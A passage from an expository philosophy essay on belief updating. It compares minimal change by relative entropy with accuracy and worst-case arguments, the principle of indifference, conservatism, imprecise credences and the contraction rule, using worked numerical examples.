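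The case is different when the evidence compares two probabilities. The voter, with her prior of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), hears from the forecaster that A is at least as likely to win as B. Using the logarithmic score, she stops at (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). She calculates expected penalties from her prior, in which B is twice as likely as A, so moving more probability from B to A looks like a loss of accuracy. By her prior, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) has an expected penalty of 1.089 and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) has one of 1.194. But the forecaster has told her that B is not twice as likely as A. If A is twice as likely as B, (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) has the lower expected penalty, 1.055 against 1.089.

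Levinstein defends the use of the prior with a thought experiment. An evil scientist will make Alice take one of two pills, each of which will replace her beliefs with a different set. She gets no new evidence, so she picks the pill whose beliefs she expects to be more accurate. Levinstein finds it odd for her to make the opposite choice if seeing the car had forced her to revise her beliefs. He adds that a good policy for responding to evidence should produce priors that work reasonably well for judging other people's beliefs, but he calls this argument rough.

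The two situations differ on the point the objection raises. Nothing has contradicted Alice's prior before she takes a pill, so she has every reason to use it, but seeing the car contradicts it. The accuracy argument works best for someone in the first situation, who still believes her prior but has to adopt probabilities of a certain kind. For example, a pollster whose employer forbids her to rate A below B should publish (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) if she wants the lowest expected logarithmic penalty. The voter isn't in that position, because she believes the forecaster.

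### The best guaranteed gain

The voter could stop asking which distribution in the information set is most plausible, and look for beliefs that do well whichever of them is correct. Suppose she measures success by how much of the logarithmic penalty she saves by leaving her prior. If a state s turns out to be true, her gain is ln(new(s)/prior(s)). The unit is the nat, which just means that the logarithm is the natural one. If q is the correct distribution, her expected gain is

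Σ q × ln(new/prior)

Her guaranteed gain is the lowest value this can take for any q in the information set.

| New beliefs | Gain if A wins | Gain if B wins | Gain if C wins | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.293, 0.293, 0.414), relative entropy | 0.381 | −0.312 | 0.035 | **0.035** |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), inverse relative entropy | 0.405 | −0.288 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), neutral rule | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 |
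| (1/2, 1/6, 1/3), average over the set | 0.916 | −0.875 | −0.182 | −0.182 |

She can ignore the case in which B is certain to win, since it doesn't fit the forecast. The worst cases to check are those in which A is certain to win, C is certain to win, or A and B each have a probability of 1/2. Every distribution that fits the forecast is a mixture of these three.

It is no accident that relative entropy comes out on top. Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, studied a game in which an observer chooses a code and nature chooses a distribution from a known set. The set has to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. If it also contains its own limit points, the best guaranteed gain over a prior μ comes from the member π* with the smallest relative entropy from μ, and the guarantee is equal to that relative entropy. The proof is short:

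1. If q is correct, the expected gain from adopting π is D(q‖μ) − D(q‖π).
2. For π = π*, the inequality that explained Gibbs conditioning says that this is at least D(π*‖μ), whichever q in the set is correct.
3. Anyone who adopts some other π has to allow for the case in which π* is correct. Her expected gain is then D(π*‖μ) − D(π*‖π), which is less than D(π*‖μ).

Doyle (1982), in *Why maximize entropy?*, presents the same idea as a game against God and proves it in half a page for news about an average. In that case, the expected gain is the same for every distribution that fits the news. Suppose the prior for a die is uniform and the news is that its expected score is 4.5. The logarithm of each face's new probability then rises linearly with the score, so the expected gain depends only on the expected score and is always about 0.178 nats.

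The argument from caution has one clear advantage over the argument from accuracy, which needs a separate rule that the new beliefs must stay inside the information set. Without that rule, a person who ranks beliefs by their expected accuracy under her prior would keep the prior. A cautious person may adopt any beliefs, and the best ones turn out to lie inside the set. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, stress that this is derived rather than assumed.

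A bet illustrates the guarantee. Suppose a bookmaker's odds match the voter's old probabilities, so that a dollar on A returns $5 and a dollar on B or C returns $2.50. She divides all her money among the candidates in the proportions 0.293, 0.293 and 0.414. Over a long series of independent elections whose chances fit the forecast, her money grows by at least about 3.6% per election. If she instead uses the proportions 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and C is certain to win every time, her money doesn't grow.

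### What caution leaves open

The result depends on the set of possible beliefs being convex. Alice and Bob, the two traders, knew that one of two published estimates was right, and two isolated points are not a convex set. The estimate with the smaller entropy relative to their prior of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Adopting it guarantees a gain of 0.189 nats, while adopting a mixture of the two estimates, about (0.21, 0.37, 0.42), guarantees 0.207. A cautious trader would therefore adopt the mixture, even though she knows neither institute published it, and this is not minimal change as Dominiak and colleagues define it.

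The result also depends on the score. Grünwald and Dawid extend the theory to other scores, each with its own measure of distance.

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected penalty by the prior | Inverse relative entropy | Squared distance |
| Best guaranteed gain over the prior | Relative entropy | Squared distance |

Squared distance is the same in both directions, so with the Brier score the two goals lead to the same beliefs. With the logarithmic score, one calculation takes its weights from the prior and the other takes them from the possible truths. A report that Doyle attributes to Roger Rosenkrantz gives a reason to prefer the logarithmic score, which is, at least roughly, the only score that always makes it best to adopt the correct distribution when we know it. This holds only if the score depends only on the probability given to the true state, and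 the Brier score also depends on the probabilities given to the other states.

If the correct distribution is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the cautious beliefs gain 0.0349 nats and the inverse relative entropy answer gains 0.0353, so caution loses little accuracy. But it protects against the possibility that C is certain to win, which the voter has no particular reason to worry about. Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether people should be this cautious. They point out that worst-case reasoning has its own problems, and that the conflicts between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating also arise in their more general setting.

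I find the choice of benchmark more troubling. If the voter judged beliefs by their penalty instead of their gain over her prior, the safest beliefs would be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Their penalty is ln 3, or about 1.10, whoever wins, while the penalty of (0.293, 0.293, 0.414) can reach 1.23. Her prior matters only because she uses it as the benchmark. Topsøe introduced the comparison for a technical reason, since the average code length is infinite for continuous quantities. Doyle's reasons are that no money should change hands when there is no news, and that "it feels like the right thing to do". In the bet, the bookmaker's odds provide a real reason for the comparison. Without a bookmaker, it is not obvious why she should care about beating a prior that she now thinks was wrong. She could plausibly answer that it still contains most of what she knows, but that is a reason to respect old beliefs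 and has nothing to do with caution.

### Caution as a reason for indifference

Some philosophers defend the principle of indifference on the grounds that equal probabilities have the lowest worst-case penalty for inaccuracy. *Justifying the principle of indifference* (Williamson, 2018) summarises an argument of this kind by Richard Pettigrew for people who have no evidence. Equal probabilities have the same inaccuracy whichever possibility is true, and any other probabilities are more inaccurate in at least one case. With three possibilities, the Brier penalty of equal probabilities is always 2/3, while that of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) rises to 0.98 if the third possibility is true. So a person who wants to minimise inaccuracy in the worst case will assign equal probabilities.

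Williamson gives a stronger argument that also covers people with some evidence. Losses should be zero for full belief in a truth, grow as that belief weakens, depend only on that belief, and add up for independent questions. These conditions lead to the logarithmic score. If the evidence shows only that the true chances lie in some convex set, the beliefs with the lowest worst-case expected loss are those in the set with the highest generalised entropy. If equal probabilities are in the set, a person should adopt them.

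The voter's forecast permits equal probabilities, so with no other evidence she should move to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The calculation is the same as the one that led to minimal change, except that it omits the comparison to her prior. If her prior had been uniform, both calculations would give the same answer, because the gain over a uniform prior is ln 3 minus the penalty. Caution can therefore support either principle, and neither argument uses the other principle as a premise. The cautious voter is also not indifferent between the distributions in the information set. If she gave them equal weight, she would adopt their average, which has the worst guarantee of the four options in the earlier table.

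Accuracy can lead to both the principle of indifference and the principle of minimal change in a similar way. Leitgeb and Pettigrew show that a person who adds up her Brier penalties over all the possible states, without weighting them, gets the lowest total by assigning equal probabilities. They deny that leaving the penalties unweighted presupposes a uniform prior, but they admit that it is a strong assumption and may seem to beg the question, and they don't insist on it.

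Philosophers also dispute whether caution is a reason to believe something or only a reason to act as if one did. Williamson starts from the view that beliefs are epistemically rational exactly when they are compatible with the evidence. On this view, someone with no evidence may believe almost anything, so a requirement to be indifferent can't be epistemic, though it can be practical. In one of Williamson's examples, a cancer patient's evidence puts her chance of survival between 0.56 and 0.86, and confident patients survive more often. She has a good practical reason to choose a degree of belief near the top of the range, but her evidence doesn't favour it over others in the range.

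The same reasoning seems to apply to minimal change. The trial is compatible with both (0.2, 0.79, 0.01) and (0.2, 0.48, 0.32), so if Williamson is right, the patient has no epistemic reason to prefer the nearer distribution unless her prior reflects further evidence. Pettigrew would dispute the starting point, since he thinks that accuracy explains why we should fit our beliefs to the evidence at all. Williamson replies with a case from Hilary Greaves. Emily can see a child in front of her. Ten more children will certainly come out to play if she is sure that no child is there, but each has only a probability of 1/2 of coming out if she is sure that one is. By denying what she sees, she gets one belief wrong and ten right. It is hard to accept accuracy as the whole of epistemic rationality if she can serve it better in this way.

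A different objection to Pettigrew's argument, from Myrvold (2017) in *Learning is a Risky Business*, is that equal probabilities make it impossible to learn from experience, as they did when every sequence of draws from the urn was equally probable. Pettigrew (2022), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, responds by no longer requiring such priors. Minimal change doesn't have this problem if the prior doesn't, because a person who seeks the best guaranteed gain over her prior will condition on the draws she observes.

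## Is keeping old beliefs reasonable in itself, and what are the alternatives?

The arguments from accuracy and caution justify minimal change as a means to some further goal. A defender of minimal change could instead hold, as a basic norm, that people should keep their beliefs unless they have a reason to change them. This view is known as conservatism. It sounds similar to the principle of indifference, since both are rules for what to do when there is no reason to do anything else.

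### Changing only what the news requires

Caticha (2014), in *Towards an Informational Pragmatic Realism*, proposes a Principle of Minimal Updating, under which people should revise their beliefs only as far as new information requires. The main argument is that people have worked hard for what they know and should not discard it until new information makes it obsolete. Without new information, they have no reason to change their minds. Caticha also sees a practical advantage in a rule about what to keep. There are many ways to change a belief but only one way to keep it the same, so such a rule leaves less to personal choice.

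The principle leads Caticha to requirements much like those of Shore and Johnson, and so to relative entropy. One requirement is that information that doesn't concern a group of states should not change the odds within that group. Caticha keeps the old odds because there is no reason to change them, but doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

Zhao defended the conservatism axiom with a similar idea from belief revision theory. Philosophers call this idea informational economy, and they apply it to the statements a person accepts, not to her probabilities.

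Much depends on what "requires" means. If news requires only what logically follows from it, the woman with the urn can stay at 0.55 when the attendant tells her that black is at least as likely as white. But the statement ruled out the urn with 40% black balls, so it supported a move to 0.7. If "requires" also covers this kind of support, the principle is that she should change her beliefs as much as the evidence warrants. Nobody disputes that, but it doesn't imply that she should adopt the nearest distribution. Caticha seems to intend the narrow meaning, since on his account a message that agrees with what we already believe carries no information and we can ignore it.

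### What to keep when the news is silent

Dietrich, List and Bradley (2015), in *Belief revision generalized*, show how much conservatism can do without a measure of distance. In one example, Ann is thinking of hiring Bob and sees an even chance that he is competent. She writes to ask whether he has work experience. Before she gets to the answer in his reply, she notices that his English is poor, and this lowers her probability that he is competent to 1/8. She had never thought about his English, so she had no likelihoods for it.

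| | Before the letter | After noticing the English |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, experienced | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Competent, inexperienced | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Not competent, experienced | 0.1 | 0.175 |
| Not competent, inexperienced | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The right-hand column follows Jeffrey's rule. When Ann reads on and learns that Bob has experience, she puts his chance of being competent at 0.1/0.275 = 4/11 and turns him down. If she had not noticed the English, she would have put it at 4/5.

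Dietrich and colleagues derive the rule from two axioms. Responsiveness requires the new beliefs to fit the news. Conservativeness requires a person to keep every conditional probability on which the news is silent. (An ordinary probability counts as conditional on the set of all states.)

Defining when news is silent on a probability is surprisingly hard. One possible definition is that the news is compatible with every value of that probability from 0 to 1. The news about Bob's competence is then silent on three probabilities: that he has experience (previously 0.5), that he has it if he is competent (0.8), and that he has it if he isn't (0.2). Ann can't keep all three, because keeping the last two changes the probability of experience to 0.8 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 7/8 = 0.275. Dietrich and colleagues prove that no responsive rule covering this kind of news can keep every probability on which the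 news is silent in this sense.

They therefore adopt a stricter definition. News is silent on a probability only if that probability can still take any value, however we fix the person's other beliefs to fit the news. Suppose we fix the probability that Bob is competent, given that he has experience, at 1. The probability that he has experience then can't exceed 1/8, so the news is not silent on it. It is still silent on the other two probabilities. With this definition, Jeffrey's rule is the only responsive and conservative rule when the news gives new probabilities of events, and Bayes' rule is the only one when the news is that an event occurred.

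Dietrich, List and Bradley (2014), in *A Unified Characterization of Belief Revision Rules*, extend the result to news about conditional probabilities, where the axioms lead to Adams conditioning. Judy Benjamin should therefore leave her probability of Blue at 1/2, whereas Caticha's version of the same norm raises it to 0.533. This disagreement weakens the argument that there is only one way to keep a belief the same. Ann could have kept her probability that Bob has experience, so we need a reason for her to keep the two conditional probabilities instead. She has one if she thinks that experience makes no difference to how well a competent or an incompetent candidate writes, because the likelihoods are then equal.

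The axioms are also too weak to justify minimal change when the news compares two probabilities. Suppose the forecaster tells the voter with the prior (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) that A is at least as likely to win as B. This doesn't restrict C's probability, whatever the odds between A and B, so C stays at 0.4. But (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0, 0.4) all satisfy both axioms. To get the first, she also has to assume that she should move no more probability from B to A than the news requires, and a lack of information gives her no reason to assume that.

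### No reason to change and no reason to discriminate

The principle of indifference compares possibilities with one another, whereas conservatism favours a person's existing belief over its alternatives. If a voter has no reason to prefer one distribution in the information set to another, indifference leads her to treat them all alike and adopt their average, (1/2, 1/6, 1/3). Conservatism leads her to choose one of them because it is close to her prior. If she has no prior, conservatism has nothing to preserve, but indifference still gives her a complete set of probabilities.

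The two reasons do agree on the odds between a narrow win for C and a landslide. Indifference about the message leaves those odds at 3 to 1, and a conservative voter keeps them because she has no reason to change them. The two reasons amount to the same thing here, since keeping the odds means treating the message as equally likely in both states.

Both principles also need a restriction on what they apply to, and the idea of having no reason doesn't provide that restriction. The woman with the bag got a contradiction by applying indifference to every list of colours, and Ann gets one by trying to keep every probability that the news leaves open.

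Caticha's appeal to hard-won knowledge works only if the prior contains some. Suppose a doctor and a patient both assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a treatment producing no, partial and complete improvement. The doctor has seen a thousand cases, and the patient is guessing. When they learn that improvement has a probability of 0.8, both keep the odds of 3 to 2 between partial and complete improvement. The doctor is keeping something she learned from her cases. The patient keeps the same odds only because she has no reason to prefer any others. This is a sensible way to avoid changing her mind at random, but it doesn't make 3 to 2 a good estimate.

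If the prior comes from the principle of indifference, conservatism also preserves whatever was arbitrary in it. The woman who was indifferent about the cubes' side lengths and her colleague who was indifferent about their volumes still disagreed after hearing the foreman's news, although neither had learned anything else about the factory.

It also matters that the voter has just learned, from a source she trusts, that her prior was wrong about A and B. The mistake may be limited to those two, or her polls may have been bad, in which case her probability for C is suspect too. Conservatism treats the mistake as limited to A and B unless she has separate evidence that it isn't. That is reasonable if her prior is well tested, but less so if she has never checked it.

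### Old news that changes beliefs

A conservative person can also lose things she has learned, as in Zhao's example of recency bias. The table extends that example to a decision maker who hears the same two statements repeatedly.

| Statement | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 is at least as likely as 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 is at least as likely as 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
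| 2 is at least as likely as 3 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 is at least as likely as 2 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.35 |

Each time she accepts one statement, her probabilities violate the other. The violations shrink but disappear only in the limit. Zhao proves that every rule satisfying the axioms of exchangeability, stationarity and reduction can produce such violations, except the radical rule. That rule moves all the probability to the favoured side, so nothing she hears later can reverse the comparison.

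In the last two rows, Zhao's decision maker hears nothing new but still changes her mind, which Caticha's principle was meant to prevent. She reacts to the repetition because she stores only her current probabilities, which don't show what she accepted before. A Bayesian with a joint prior would not react to it.

She could avoid the problem by remembering both statements and applying them together to her original prior. Minimising inverse relative entropy then directly gives each state a probability of 1/3. Informational economy seems to recommend this too, since she can keep the first statement when she learns the second. So she has to choose whether to conserve her latest probabilities or the statements she has accepted. Conserving the statements seems better, but it requires her to keep a record of them all and recalculate from her original prior every time she learns a new one.

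### A false story that sounds familiar

People who know that someone is conservative about changing her beliefs can take advantage of it. Dominiak and colleagues describe a game in which two senders, who we can think of as politicians, try to influence a receiver, who we can think of as a voter. The right level of some policy is 1/5, 2/5 or 4/5, and the voter supports the level she expects to be right. One politician wants her to support as high a level as possible, and the other wants her to support as low a level as possible. Both know the true probabilities of the three levels. Each publishes a set of probabilities and incurs a penalty of twice the squared distance between that set and the true one. The voter adopts whichever published set is nearer to her prior, as measured by inverse relative entropy.

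| | Probabilities of 1/5, 2/5 and 4/5 | Distance from the prior | Level she supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter's prior | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0 | 0.32 |
| Truth, published by the first politician | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.088 | 0.40 |
| Story published by the second | (28/60, 25/60, 7/60) | 0.037 | 0.353 |

The voter believes the second politician because the false story is closer to what she already thought. Dominiak and colleagues print the last of the story's three probabilities as 5/60, but the three would then not add up to 1, and their formula gives 7/60. They conclude that if the penalties are high enough, one politician always tells the truth, and the voter believes the other, whose interests are closer to her prior.

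With the penalty in this example, the first politician could do slightly better by distorting the truth a little too, for instance by publishing (0.473, 0.362, 0.165). This is a little nearer to the prior than the rival story, and it raises the voter's level to 0.371. The gain of 0.018 outweighs the penalty of 0.016. At much higher penalties, distorting the truth no longer benefits the first politician.

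A defender of conservatism could blame the voter's interpretation of the news. She accepts that one of the two accounts is right but doesn't consider who gains from each. If she did, a story's closeness to her prior would make her suspicious when it came from someone who wanted her to stay there. But then she would be using likelihoods, her opinions about how the messages arise, and minimal change was supposed to work without them.

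### What can a conservative person learn?

In *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) ask when a conservative learner finds the truth. Their learner ranks possible worlds by plausibility instead of assigning them probabilities. Under minimal revision, when she observes something, she moves the most plausible worlds in which it is true to the top and leaves the rest of the ranking as it was. She succeeds if the true world is eventually alone at the top and stays there.

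Minimal revision can't solve every problem that other methods can. Suppose a patient has one of three illnesses. The first causes only a fever, the second only a rash, and the third both. The doctor hears about symptoms that are present but never about ones that are absent.

1. To be able to recognise the first illness, she must rank it above the third from the start. A patient with the first illness only ever reports a fever, which fits both, so nothing would separate them later. For the same reason, she must rank the second illness above the third.
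2. If the patient has the third illness and reports a fever, the first illness moves to the top.
3. If the patient then reports a rash, the second illness moves to the top, although it doesn't cause a fever.
4. Further reports of fever and rash only make the first two illnesses change places.

A doctor who rules out the illnesses that don't fit would find the answer after two reports. The conservative doctor never finds it because her ranking doesn't record that she has already heard about the fever.

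Baccini and colleagues prove that minimal revision succeeds whenever each world has a finite set of observations that are all true in that world and not all true in any other. The learner can start by ranking all worlds equally, which they describe as unbiased, and then keep every world that fits what she has observed until only one is left. It follows that she can solve any problem with finitely many worlds in which she can observe absences as well as presences.

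An indifferent starting point therefore suits a conservative learner in these problems. This result concerns which rankings work, and it doesn't mean that conservatism follows from indifference. In other problems, an equal ranking fails. For example, if p and q are both true in one world and only q is true in another, the learner has to rank the second world above the first, because otherwise repeated observations of q would never let her tell them apart.

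For finitely many worlds, Baccini and colleagues characterise every starting ranking that works. Each world must be among the most plausible worlds given at least one observation that is true in it. If another world ties with it given that observation, some further observation must put the first world ahead.

Even the equal ranking can fail if some reports are wrong, including when later reports correct them. Suppose there are four possibilities, with or without fever and with or without a rash, and the truth is a fever without a rash. The doctor ranks all four equally and hears "rash", "no fever", "fever", and then "no rash" every time after that. The first two reports are wrong, and the next two correct them. When she first hears "no rash", the two possibilities without a rash are still tied, because every earlier report moved only possibilities with a rash to the top. Both now move up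 together and stay tied, so she can't decide whether the patient has a fever, although the last report about fever was correct.

Striking out possibilities fails here too, because the first mistake permanently rules out the truth. A third method, which moves all the worlds that fit an observation above all those that don't, can recover from mistakes once they are corrected.

These results concern rankings, so they don't directly show what happens to someone who minimises an f-divergence. If she learns that an event occurred, she conditions on it, which rules out possibilities. But Zhao's example shows a similar loss of earlier information when what she learns is a comparison.

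### Keeping several answers

A person who can't justify moving to any one distribution could decline to choose. Leendert Huisman defends this option in *On Indeterminate Updating of Credences* (2014), arguing that the rational response to news like Judy Benjamin's is generally a family of probability distributions, and that the same holds wherever people traditionally minimise relative entropy.

This avoids the choice of a measure only if something else determines the family. Judy could include all the answers from different measures of distance, but then the range depends on which measures she admits. The measures discussed for her problem give Blue probabilities from 0.464 to 0.556. She could instead allow any likelihoods for the message that are consistent with it, but then Blue can have any probability between 0 and 1.

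A voter who held a range of probabilities would also have to make decisions with it. Suppose her probabilities that A wins run from 0.3 to 0.6. If she trades only when every probability in the range favors the trade, she will buy a ticket that pays $100 if A wins for less than $30 and sell it for more than $60. At prices in between she does nothing, and if she has to choose, she needs another rule.

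Roger White, who defends the principle of indifference, has a well-known argument against holding a range of probabilities. In one version, a woman has no idea whether a certain river flows north, and her probabilities for "north" run from 0.1 to 0.9. A friend who knows the answer covers both faces of a fair coin, writes the true answer on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and tosses it. The coin lands with "north" facing up.

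Before the toss, she gave heads a probability of 1/2. She now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the river flows north, so she must have the same attitude to both claims.

- If a member of her family gives "north" a probability of x, the same member now gives heads a probability of x. Her probabilities for heads therefore run from 0.1 to 0.9.
- If the coin had landed with "not north" facing up, that member would have given heads a probability of 1 − x. The range would again have been 0.1 to 0.9.

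She knows before the toss that her opinion about a fair coin will spread out like this whatever she sees. White finds this absurd. If she follows the principle of indifference and gives "north" a probability of 1/2 from the start, her probability for heads stays at 1/2.

James Joyce is the best-known defender of ranges against this argument. One reply is to check each probability function in the family separately. Each gives the two inscriptions an equal probability of landing face up, and gives heads a probability of x after one and 1 − x after the other. These average 1/2, so every function satisfies the reflection requirement. The range is the same after either result, but each function's probability for heads depends on which result occurs.

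Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account can lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with reflection, so its defenders must either give a compelling reason to reject reflection or accept precise probabilities in White's example.

The reply does explain why the toss is evidence. Someone who was fairly sure that the river flows north should think it fairly likely that the coin landed heads. But the woman's range still puts her at a disadvantage. Before the toss, she would have bought a $1 ticket on heads for anything below 50 cents. After seeing the inscription, she would pay at most 10 cents, although the inscription alone gave her no idea which side had landed up.

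### Moving part of the way

The conservative voter accepts everything her source tells her but goes no further than she has to. Someone who isn't sure how far to trust a source might do neither. Ke and colleagues propose what they call the contraction rule for recommendations from a source whose workings the decision maker doesn't understand. Her new belief is

new = ε × prior + (1 − ε) × ρ

Here ρ is a belief that fits the recommendation, and ε is the weight she leaves on her prior. The more she trusts the recommendation, the smaller ε is. Both ρ and ε depend on the recommendation but not on her prior. In the mixture that Kovach and colleagues fitted to their photograph experiment, by contrast, people moved towards the compatible belief nearest their prior.

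Suppose an app recommends a Thai restaurant to someone choosing between it and an Italian one. She will like one of them better, and she sets ρ = 0.7 for the Thai restaurant and ε = 0.5. The last column shows what Bayes' rule would give if the recommendation were 7/3 times as likely when she would prefer the Thai restaurant as when she would prefer the Italian one.

| Old probability for Thai | Minimal change | Contraction rule | Bayes' rule |
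|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

In the first row, one recommendation is not enough to convince her. If several independent apps of similar quality agree, her confidence rises from 0.45 to 0.575, then to about 0.64, and approaches 0.7. Minimal change would leave her at 0.5 however many apps agreed. But the last row looks wrong, because recommending the Thai restaurant makes her less confident in it.

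Ke and colleagues derive the rule from two main postulates. First, if one person is less confident than another that the Thai restaurant is better, hearing the same recommendation must not make her the more confident of the two. Second, if independent sources of the same quality keep repeating a recommendation, they must eventually convince her, or almost convince her.

The second postulate conflicts with Bayes' rule. In the paper's example, one option pays 1 in the first of two states, another pays 1 in the second state, and a safe option pays 0.6 in both. The safe option is best when the first state has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose independent sources keep recommending the safe option to someone. If she thinks this recommendation is even slightly more likely in one state than in the other, Bayes' rule eventually makes her nearly certain of that state, where the safe option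 is no longer best. If she thinks it is equally likely in both, her probabilities never change. Under the contraction rule, she settles on a probability at which the safe option is best. This is attractive for someone who distrusts her own opinions about the sources, but someone who knows how they work should prefer the Bayesian answer.

It may also seem reasonable that someone who hears the Thai and Italian restaurants recommended alternately should end up thinking them equally good. Ke and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy both this condition and their requirement about confidence. Minimal change violates the general form of the confidence requirement, and the contraction rule violates the first condition. If an Italian recommendation has ρ = 0.3 and the same ε, the contraction rule leaves her probability for the Thai restaurant alternating between about 0.57 and 0.43, always in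 favour of the restaurant recommended last.

The contraction rule doesn't remove order effects. Starting from 0.2, she reaches 0.375 if the Thai recommendation comes first and 0.475 if the Italian one does. Ke and colleagues report that Park and Tayawa (2022) found these effects in an earlier version of the rule and proposed a rule for a narrower class of cases in which order doesn't matter.

The postulates require only that ρ fit the recommendation and that ε be less than 1, so the person using the contraction rule has to choose both herself. Unlike the conservative voter, she doesn't have to believe a source completely, but she must know how far to trust each recommendation and what belief it points to. If she knows that much, she may also be able to say roughly how likely the source was to make the recommendation in each state, and could then use Bayes' rule.
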